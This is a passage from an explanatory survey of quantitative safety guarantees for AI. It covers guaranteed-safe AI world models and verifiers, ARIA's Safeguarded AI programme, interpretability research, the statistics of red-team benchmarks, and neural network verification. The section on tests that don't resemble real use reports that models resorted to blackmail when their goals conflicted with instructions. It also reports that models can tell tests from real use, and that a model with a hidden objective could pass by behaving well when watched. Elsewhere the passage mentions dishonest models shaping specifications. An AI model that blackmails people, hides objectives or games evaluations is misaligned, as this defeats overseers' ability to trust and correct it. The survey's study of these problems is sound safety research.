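1. The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier guarantees, in numbers, that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
3. The world model covers every possible future effect that matters to the specification, and errs on the side of caution where feasible.

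One form the guarantee can take is a bound that holds for every world model M in some set:

P_M(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε

A formal proof that no violation can occur corresponds to ε = 0. The definition also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit as computation grows. It does not restrict how the AI system itself is built, so the system can remain a black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 in one column does not mean the same as level 4 in another.

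| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
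| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten rules for a few simple properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics | Logical formula with learned parts for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, guided by the system's internal states |
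| 6 | – | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, or a formal proof |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

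The world-model scale has no model at level 0, where the designers leave their assumptions unstated, or at level 5, where they don't need any. The proof that bubblesort works is at level 5 because it doesn't depend on anything outside the program. No car could reach that level, since one can always imagine a world in which braking makes things worse. For verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues want level 8 or above, and they consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because people only need to understand the proof checker. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be at level 9.

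An uncertain world model weakens the guarantee, and sometimes the designers can calculate by how much. Suppose the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, and someone has proved the system safe for n steps according to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that the system will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000, that probability is at least about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000, which a controller making ten decisions a second completes in less than 17 minutes.

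People are especially hard to model. An accurate simulation of a person would itself be a form of general intelligence, and would probably be unreadable. In the framework, the world model can instead list a range of things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever they choose. A delivery robot's model, for example, might allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Robust control treated the ship's rudder errors in the same way. A wider range makes the guarantee more reliable, but it may leave the robot with no safe action except standing still.

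A whole system can be easier to specify than each of its parts. Nobody can say exactly which images show a pedestrian, so the vision network in a driverless car has no complete specification. The requirement that the car not hit anyone is much easier to state, using positions and speeds. A proof that the car meets this requirement still has to allow for the vision network's errors.

In 2024, producing the proofs looked like one of the main obstacles. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training an AI system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it could write proofs without learning much about the outside world. General-purpose models have since become very good at writing them, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. This progress helps the verifier much more than the other two components, because the statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and no comparable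 library defines harm to people.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to put the framework into practice is Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, launched it in 2024 with David Dalrymple as its director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the budget at £59 million.

Dalrymple's original thesis for the programme centred on a *gatekeeper*, a set of AI tools that would keep an autonomous system within agreed limits. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, would help experts write a world model and a specification. Other copies of these models would search for proofs, which a verified checker would test. A third group would be trained into easily verified controllers, with a safer backup in case verification failed. One example specification limited the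 probability that the system injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

Dalrymple quotes Sutton's case for learning, *The Bitter Lesson*, and agrees that people should not try to write down every kind of thing the world contains. The programme would instead build a language in which AI systems and experts could write and combine many kinds of models, covering subjects from power grids to epidemics. People would still audit the finished models, which Sutton doesn't call for.

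ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. It wanted to show that a gatekeeper could improve on existing methods in both performance and robustness in at least one field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Its larger, political aim was to convince developers that this route could deliver the benefits of advanced AI within about 15 years, with worthwhile profits along the way, so that they might agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees.

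In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part just before it was due to choose a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities without special training. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into the tools, and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids and air traffic control now depend on. He also expected AI developers to use the tools in training, because a model can't satisfy a proof checker by writing code that merely passes the tests.

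ARIA then cancelled the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. It let existing projects finish, including one that models medicine supply chains. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

The second thesis, which Ammann set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, also drops the political aim for now. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. AI agents can write software far faster than people can verify it, and the tools are meant to let large numbers of agents produce proofs along with their code. There is some precedent in HACMS, an earlier American programme in which verified components such as seL4, the small core of an operating system, withstood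 sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

Cybersecurity suits the method because the rules of a programming language already supply much of the world model. Choosing it makes success more likely but postpones the harder test of domains where less of the world model is available in advance. ARIA changed direction because of the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, not because anyone had shown that gatekeepers don't work. The programme has not yet shown that a gatekeeper can run a power grid better than existing methods.

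Ammann also asks how much AI can help with this work, which still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, even with a sound proof checker. The checker will catch a false proof from a dishonest model, but the same model may also have helped to write the specification and the world model, which people have to check themselves. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in those two. Funding under the second thesis therefore goes to ways of showing reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

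### Scientist AI

Bengio's proposal, *Scientist AI*, is a variant in which a neural network takes over much of the verifier's role. The system would explain and predict events without goals of its own. As a safeguard, it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe the underlying method, in which a network learns how probable each of many theories T is, given the data D. The probability that an action causes harm is then an average over the theories:

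P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(harm | action, T)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 99% and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm. A rival theory has a probability of 1% and gives the action a 50% chance of causing harm. The average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 0.6%, so a safeguard with a limit of 0.2% blocks the action. If the network did not include the rival theory, its estimate would be 0.1% and the safeguard would allow the action.

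In theory, the network's estimates approach the correct probabilities as its size and training increase. This guarantee doesn't show how far any particular network is from the correct probabilities. The method can handle questions for which nobody can write a complete world model by hand, but its users get a weaker assurance than the car's designers did.

### Which tasks suit this approach

A task suits a proposer and checker if it has an exact specification and its answers are easy to check. Mathematical proofs and some programming tasks qualify. For example, an AI that translates a program into another language could supply a proof that the two versions always behave the same way. Run-time assurance needs a safe set and a backup that can keep the system inside it. That is easier for a robot arm that can stop than for an aircraft, which has to keep flying.

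For larger systems, Dalrymple's original thesis focuses on problems that scientists already understand in principle and that are hard mainly because they have many interacting parts. An electricity grid is a good candidate because the physics is well known and engineers can measure what is happening. Some dangerous equipment may need only a narrow guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which would be useful whatever AI system sent the order.

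Advice is much harder because whether a suggestion harms someone depends on their health, money, plans and relationships, and on what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring a chatbot never to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would need a reliable way to tell what the chatbot believes. A simpler rule, such as a list of forbidden phrases, is easy to check, but a capable system could satisfy it while giving terrible advice. There is also no obvious backup, because refusing to answer, though harmless when someone wants help with a crossword, could harm someone describing the symptoms of a stroke.

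Persuasion is also hard to check, because a checker could confirm that every sentence in a conversation is true and still miss that the selection of facts was misleading. The harm is a change in what somebody believes, and it builds up over many messages. A safe set would have to describe acceptable states of a person's mind, which nobody knows how to define or measure.

Open-ended research can be only partly specified. A checker can test a proof, and a monitor can keep a laboratory robot away from dangerous temperatures. But no specification can determine which question is worth asking, whether a new concept is useful, or whether publishing a discovery would do more harm than good. Alpöge and Claude had an advantage that most researchers lack, because mathematicians had agreed on the exact question more than a century earlier.

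## Whether the knowledge in a capable system can be readable

A proof that a car will stop before an obstacle needs only a few equations about how the car moves. A system that could run a household or a laboratory would have to know millions of things, and anyone auditing its world model would have to understand them. Even researchers who want understandable AI disagree about whether people could ever do that.

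### Facts that nobody writes down

In the discussion of Johannes Mayer's plan to write the algorithms of intelligence directly, Steven Byrnes posed a dilemma about how a system would come to know trivial facts, such as that tyres are usually black. Programmers who have to write such facts into the source code will never finish. Doug Lenat's Cyc project spent decades entering common-sense knowledge by hand without producing a generally capable system. Otherwise, a learning algorithm has to find the facts in data, and nothing makes it label what it finds in English. The result might be a giant table with entries such as "entity 92852384 implies entity 8593483 with probability 0.36". The system's goals would refer to these entities too, so engineers would struggle to tell what the goals meant or how they would apply in a new situation.

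Mayer answered that even this table would be progress, because people would at least know that it contained entities and implications, which is more than they know about the weights of a neural network. Byrnes replied that machine learning already works this way, with algorithms that people understand and learned content that they don't.

Mayer and Byrnes then argued about how much a better format would help. Mayer's example was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. A trained network can do this by converting the numbers into waves and combining those, whereas a Python programmer writes one obvious line. Byrnes objected that this line contains no learned numbers, and that no program could do a real-world task without them. As a fairer comparison, he suggested an image classifier with 100 million weights and another with 5 million lines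 of Python and a million meaningless variable names. He agreed that the Python would be easier to study, but not by much. At ten seconds a line, a full-time reader would need about seven years to read it once, and would still have to work out what the names meant.

Mayer's better argument is that designers may not need to read what a system has learned if they can control the form it takes. Programmers using the language C often avoid the "goto" command, which makes a program jump to another line, because code without it is easier to follow, whatever it does. Someone who understood a learning algorithm well enough might impose similar rules on everything it stored. Software could also rewrite the stored program into a tidier one that behaves the same way.

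This could make analysis much easier, but rules about how knowledge is stored don't settle what it means. As Byrnes pointed out, the difference between advising a person and manipulating them doesn't depend on whether a system stores its knowledge as a graph or as a table of weights. Mayer hoped to find a property that would keep dangerous minds out of the world model, but said he didn't know what that property was.

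### What the labels contribute

Some kinds of model seem to avoid the problem because people can read them at a glance. Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this impression comes mostly from the labels. His example is a causal diagram, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. In his diagram, the season affects how often it rains and how often people use the sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

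Now replace the names with letters. The arrows run from A to B and C, from B and C to D, and from D to E, and the model's calculations use only these probabilities:

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A) × P(D | B, C) × P(E | D)

The same structure fits another of Wentworth's examples equally well.

| Variable | Pavement | Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| A | Season | Season |
| B | Sprinkler | Room temperature |
| C | Rain | Exercise |
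| D | Wet pavement | Quality of sleep |
| E | Slippery pavement | Productivity the next day |

The unlabelled diagram still shows that once D is known, A, B and C reveal nothing more about E. But the arrows don't show that D has anything to do with water, and they don't even distinguish the sprinkler from the rain, because B and C have identical connections. To find out what D stands for, someone would have to compare its values with events in the world, as researchers do when they try to find out what a neuron in a network responds to. Wentworth concludes that a label such as "tree" makes a variable no easier to verify. He adds that neural networks may even have an advantage, because their lack of labels makes people's ignorance obvious.

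The argument applies best to models that an algorithm has learned from raw data. In NET-VISA, the system for detecting nuclear tests, the variable "depth" has both a name and a connection to something people can measure, because seismologists supplied tables that predict when a wave from a given depth will reach each station. A learned variable has no such connection unless somebody builds or discovers one.

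Commenters on Wentworth's essay accepted much of this but objected that opacity comes in degrees. A method that needs 5 unlabelled numbers to do a task is clearly easier to understand than one that needs 5,000, although the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters. Another commenter pointed out that a known structure can be valuable even when its contents are obscure. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a particular method of inference on a huge causal diagram, they would consider that a major advance, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Engineers who build the system that way know this from the start. Wentworth found the argument decent and partly accepted it.

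A commenter who works on probabilistic programming gave examples of large models that people can read, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan image-rendering software, and the GLEAMviz epidemic simulator. Perhaps no one understands the whole of any one of these, but specialists can understand and change its parts. The examples show that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. However, people wrote them, and software that can write such programs from data was still at an early stage when the discussion took place in 2022.

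A world model would also need knowledge that these programs don't contain. This might include the hunch that a particular inequality is worth trying on a certain type of mathematical problem, or whatever Martin Luther King Jr. knew about writing a speech. Much of this knowledge has no established name, so even an honest labeller would have trouble describing it.

### Whether a powerful predictor has to be complicated

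Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* gives a more theoretical reason for doubt. It cites a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) about endless sequences of 0s and 1s. The *complexity* K of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so 010101… has low complexity. A predictor is a program that reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It *learns to predict* a sequence if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

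Legg proves that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

K(p) > n − c

Here K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. So the predictor must be roughly as complex as the most complex sequences in the set it can learn.

The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor p always gets wrong. At each step, a program runs p on the symbols so far and outputs the opposite of its guess. If p starts by guessing 0 and afterwards guesses that the last symbol will repeat, the program outputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is a very simple pattern. The program consists of p and a few extra lines, so the complexity of its output is at most K(p) + c. Since p can't learn this sequence, the sequence's complexity must be greater than n. Therefore n is less than K(p) + c, which is the theorem.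 The same problem arises if the predictor gives probabilities, because a similar program can output whichever symbol has the lower probability.

The result is correct, but it doesn't show that knowledge has to be unreadable. Complexity here means program length, and a long program can be well organised. Legg also describes a predictor close to the minimum length. It runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, finds one whose output matches the symbols so far, and copies that program's next symbol. It needs the number of programs that produce output forever, so that it can tell when to stop waiting for the others. For n = 1,000, this number has about 300 digits. That number accounts for nearly all of the complexity the theorem requires, and the rest is a short procedure that Legg explains in a paragraph.

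The theorem also concerns the predictor's program before it has read any data, not what it stores afterwards. A short program can learn to predict a sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever by storing the bits when it first sees them. Similarly, a short learning algorithm could learn the colour of tyres from data. Wyeth applies the theorem to a trained language model, which is reasonable because the weights are then part of the program that makes the predictions. Even so, learning every sequence of complexity up to a million would require only about a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is far too little to explain why language models need billions of weights.

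Another of Legg's results shows where the difficulty comes from. One small, fixed predictor can learn to predict every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a complex predictor. But the small predictor is too slow to use. After 50 symbols, its next guess could take about 5 × 10³⁰ steps.

Legg notes that a similar theorem holds if complexity includes computing time. A short, fast predictor will therefore fail on some sequence that is also short to describe and fast to produce. This gives Wyeth's view some support, since a practical system can save time by storing many precomputed results. But the theorem doesn't establish whether people could read those results.

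Legg also proves that, for any consistent set of axioms able to express claims about what predictors learn, there is a level of complexity beyond which nobody can prove from those axioms that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even if it does. Legg estimates that this level is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms. The limit applies to proofs that a system can learn everything in a very broad class. Like Rice's theorem, it does not rule out proofs of narrower claims about particular systems.

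One of Wyeth's more intuitive arguments is that perfectly compressed information looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a system that understands a great deal might look random from outside. But a compressed encyclopedia also looks like noise until someone decompresses it, so a file's appearance is a poor guide to whether people could read its contents in another format. Wyeth still sees value in theory, because deeper understanding could probably lead to much safer algorithms by helping designers choose more wisely what the system optimises.

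### Compressing the world into readable definitions

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, answered Legg's theorem differently. Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they can go straight to the article they need. In 2025 Ruthenis proposed a research programme to build a world model organised in a similar way. The model would have no goals of its own, and people would search it for useful knowledge, such as how to align a more powerful AI system. Ruthenis compared reading it to understanding a vast program while learning new physics from a textbook.

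The proposed method is compression. In a set of records about 1,000 cars, describing the colour, shape and material of all 4,000 tyres takes far more space than defining "tyre" once and noting the exceptions. An algorithm that looked for the shortest exact description of varied data would therefore tend to discover useful concepts and store shared information only once. It could find that tyres are usually black without anyone writing that fact down.

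The shortest description might still be in a language that no human could follow. Ruthenis would therefore measure its length in a language people already know, such as Python. The algorithm could invent new terms, but it would have to define them in Python, and the definitions would count towards the total length. Including a neural network would add a lot of length because the description would have to list every weight. Ruthenis expects a chain of simple definitions to be shorter. A reader could then trace any unfamiliar term back to Python, one manageable step at a time.

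Ruthenis is optimistic mainly because people can understand organisms and economies by dividing them into parts, even though they can keep only a few things in mind at once. This suggests that the structure of the world itself suits such division. Human brains also build their models of the world with fairly little computation. Ruthenis also argues that readability should add only a fixed amount to a model's size, however large the model, because a fixed-size program can translate any general-purpose programming language into another.

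That last argument is weak, because translating a network into code doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. A short Python program can run any neural network if it has a file of the network's weights, but the file is as hard to read as before. The proposal assumes that a shorter description exists without such a file, and that an algorithm can find it. No algorithm can find the shortest description in every case, so this one would have to look for a good approximation.

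Ruthenis divides the work into three problems, and in 2025 they were at very different stages:

- *Learning abstractions* means finding the rule that connects parts to a whole, such as cells to an organism. Ruthenis considered the theory of this well developed.
- *Recognising known things in an unfamiliar form* would include identifying a strawberry from a description of its molecules. Ruthenis had a concept of how this might work but no settled mathematics.
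- *Assembling the data* means dividing raw observations into comparable examples, so that the first step has something to work on. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about this.

One critic questioned whether any language could keep every idea readable. Python may be easier to read than C, but some Python programs are still very hard to understand. Ruthenis replied that part of the hope is that the structure of the universe won't require such programs. The search for brevity makes the objection more serious, since programmers who compete to write the shortest code produce programs that are notoriously hard to follow. Ruthenis expects some of this and thinks practical adjustments could reduce it.

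The comparison with human minds is also disputed. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules, and a good scientist may not be able to explain how they choose a promising experiment. Ruthenis answers that everything people consciously know, including all of published science, is in a form they can examine. But scientists have to put their results into words for others to use, so published science may give a misleading picture of how individual minds reach those results.

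One critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that a readable model extracted from a future "GPT-10" would be only about as useful as GPT-6. Another applied Sutton's Bitter Lesson, arguing that developers will gain more from enlarging systems they can't read than from careful work on readable ones. Ruthenis intends to automate every step except the final reading, so that the method would benefit from computing power too. The second critic doubted that anyone could automate those steps before AI could do most AI research by itself. Ruthenis hadn't yet worked out two of the three problems, so there was little evidence to settle the matter.

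### Training networks to be readable

A less ambitious approach is to keep training neural networks but change the training so that people can understand more of the result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code with most of their connections removed. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero, keeping fewer and fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

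They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a piece of quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of connected parts, that could perform it while everything else stayed fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the model was using it.

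The circuit for closing quotations has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head, one unit of an attention layer, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark. The neurons acquired these roles during training. Gao and colleagues labeled them afterward and tested the labels by changing the neurons' values, which is the work Wentworth says any learned model requires.

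Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Longer text can dilute this signal. For example, two opening brackets among 40 symbols give an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to predict correctly that long nested lists would confuse the model, a fault that a test with short lists would have missed. Such lists also confused ordinary networks of similar ability.

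Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. Each took about a day, and they understood one of them only partly. They don't expect the method to produce a readable version of a leading model. One encouraging trend is that larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to read than smaller ones. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on interpreting networks, still described the extra computation and the limit on size as unsolved problems.

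A small circuit for one task may also leave most of a network unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore examined individual weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They removed one weight at a time, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance while applying to no more than half of the text.

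By the strictest test, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a short, reliable rule. The figure was 9.6% for another sparse model, 1.5% for a comparable ordinary model and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary model trained on more varied text. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model still had no such rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

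Guide Labs, an AI company, has tried a cheaper method on a much larger model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). They first built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and used software to label over a trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that language models process. They then added a layer just before the model's output. The score for each possible token is a sum of three parts:

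score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

Users can see how much each concept contributed, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

To measure how much this layer reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found that it had a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with scale, partly because the concept library stays the same size. The layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in a very small model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This put the smallest models at an unusual disadvantage, so the trend looks better than it would if the library grew with the model.

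After training to follow instructions, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six standard tests. LLaMA2 7B, an older model of similar size, scored 27.9%, and LLaMA3 8B scored 55.4%. The models Steerling-8B was compared with used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so the scores don't isolate the effect of readability on performance. All of these models are far weaker than today's leading ones.

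Steerling-8B is also only partly readable. The concept layer accounts for about 89% of the total size of the contributions to its output, but this figure includes unlabelled concepts that the model learned on its own. Below that layer is a large neural network that holds most of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand all of it. They also point out that a labelled concept can carry information its name doesn't indicate, such as a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The model's accounts would then correctly show how much the concept affected an answer, but a reader would be wrong about what had affected it.

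## What can be guaranteed about a trained network

Engineers who can't read most of a network can still test it. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out a failure rate, with 95% confidence, if a system with that rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing the record. The borderline case is

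(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, and it gives the limit of 3 failures in a million for a sorter that passes a million tests.

Tests of a system that runs continuously are measured in hours instead of trials. Aircraft designers often aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing could confirm this only after about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years, and retraining the network would mean starting the test again. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes the general argument for ordinary software, so the difficulty isn't specific to neural networks.

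### What a safety benchmark can support

Chatbot developers can run tests much faster than aircraft designers, and some of the harms they look for are fairly common. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to these prompts, its rate of harmful answers on such prompts is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence.

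The same result is weak evidence about rarer harms. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and one that does so half as often has a 77% chance, so a clean record does little to distinguish them. The table shows how many prompts a model must pass to rule out a given rate, and how many it must pass to reduce the odds that it has that rate rather than half that rate to a tenth of their initial value.

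| Rate of harmful answers | To rule it out with 95% confidence | To cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,514 |

Kaur looked at eight benchmarks, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Seven are big enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 100, but none can rule out one in 1,000. Software can generate far more prompts, but many would be variations on the same few templates. If prompts come in families of 25 and results within a family correlate at 0.1, then 520 prompts give about as much information as 520/(1 + 24 × 0.1) = 153 independent ones.

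Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a team's methods would draw harmful behaviour out of 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing harmful in a new model, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence about a harm rate of one in 1,000. But if the team's methods also drew harmful behaviour out of 85% of acceptable models, the odds would fall by only a third. Testers therefore need to know both rates. They can estimate the first by trying their methods on a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but rarely publish the success rate.

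### When the tests don't resemble real use

Like the limit for the sorter, these limits hold only if the trials are representative of real use. Otherwise, the network may fail in situations that users often encounter but the trials rarely covered. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On the measures used, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, so they don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

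The average failure rate is almost irrelevant when a network faces an attacker. If one prompt in a billion defeats a safeguard, an ordinary user will probably never type it, but an attacker can search for it and, once they find it, use it every time.

A more serious problem is that some models can recognise tests. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites experiments in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail when their goals conflicted with instructions, and could distinguish a test from real use. A model that has a hidden objective but behaves well whenever it detects a test will produce the same test record as a model with no hidden objective. The record therefore provides no evidence about which model the testers have, however many tests they run.

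Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests can support claims about bias, robustness to specified changes, and the presence of an ability. For example, a model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can. They think such tests can't establish that a model is free of deception or hidden objectives, although several recent laws and guidelines call for evidence that it is.

Evidence from inside the network may fill part of the gap. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity detected 95–99% of its deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. These rates were measured on the kinds of concealment the researchers tried, so a different kind might escape detection. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators usually don't have. Seth and Sankarapu say that research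 on the insides of networks isn't yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

### Proving a property for every input in a range

A network's weights define an exact calculation, so software can also try to prove properties of the network. A *network verifier* takes the weights, a set of inputs and a required property, and searches for either a proof that the property holds for every input in the set or a counterexample. A typical property is *local robustness*, which holds for a correctly classified photograph if changing its pixels by less than some limit never changes the network's answer.

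The simplest method pushes ranges through the network instead of individual numbers. Consider two neurons that use the common function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The neurons are identical, and the output is the difference between them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

The output y is always 0. Suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be anything between 0 and 1. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Using only those ranges, the verifier computes a range of −1 to 1 for y. This range is correct but much too wide, because the method doesn't keep track of the fact that h₁ and h₂ are equal. In a deep network, this excess width grows from layer to layer until the computed range is useless.

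A better method tracks how each neuron depends on the input. Both neurons compute ReLU(z), where z = x₁ − x₂. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) lies between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 1/2. When the verifier subtracts one neuron's bounds from the other's, the z/2 terms cancel, so y must lie between −1/2 and 1/2. The verifier can get the exact answer by splitting the problem into two cases. Both neurons output z if z is positive and 0 if it isn't, so y is always 0.

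Splitting makes exact methods slow because each neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers eliminate most cases without examining them, but no known method does this efficiently for every network. One reason is that a network can encode a hard logic puzzle. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 only when the condition "a or b or not c" is false. With one such neuron for each condition in the puzzle, finding an input that makes them all output 0 means solving the puzzle.

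*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools do. The main part of the competition had 467 networks and 3,373 problems, with average time limits ranging from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across problem sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. The table gives examples of what the competitors attempted.

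| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region of 30-number codes gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turning advice meets set conditions across ranges of five flight measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
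| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to an image don't change the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and the whole image don't change the label |

The high success rate covers a mixture of easy and hard problems, and only 18 of them were for the largest network, VGG-16. Some of those allow only a single pixel to change. An 8-billion-parameter language model, which is small by today's standards, is nearly 60 times as large as VGG-16.

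The properties are also much narrower than what people want from an AI system. In the sentence problems, a separate language model turns sentences into codes, and a proof covers every point in a box around the codes for one sentence and its known rephrasings. It doesn't cover a new rephrasing whose code falls outside the box, or any error the language model makes in producing the codes.

Engineers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but this tends to make it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. A verifier could prove that for 66.0% of the images, the network's answer was correct and would stay the same under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. For another network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. The proposer of these problems attempted 60,000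 such proofs on six networks, and 2,994 were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

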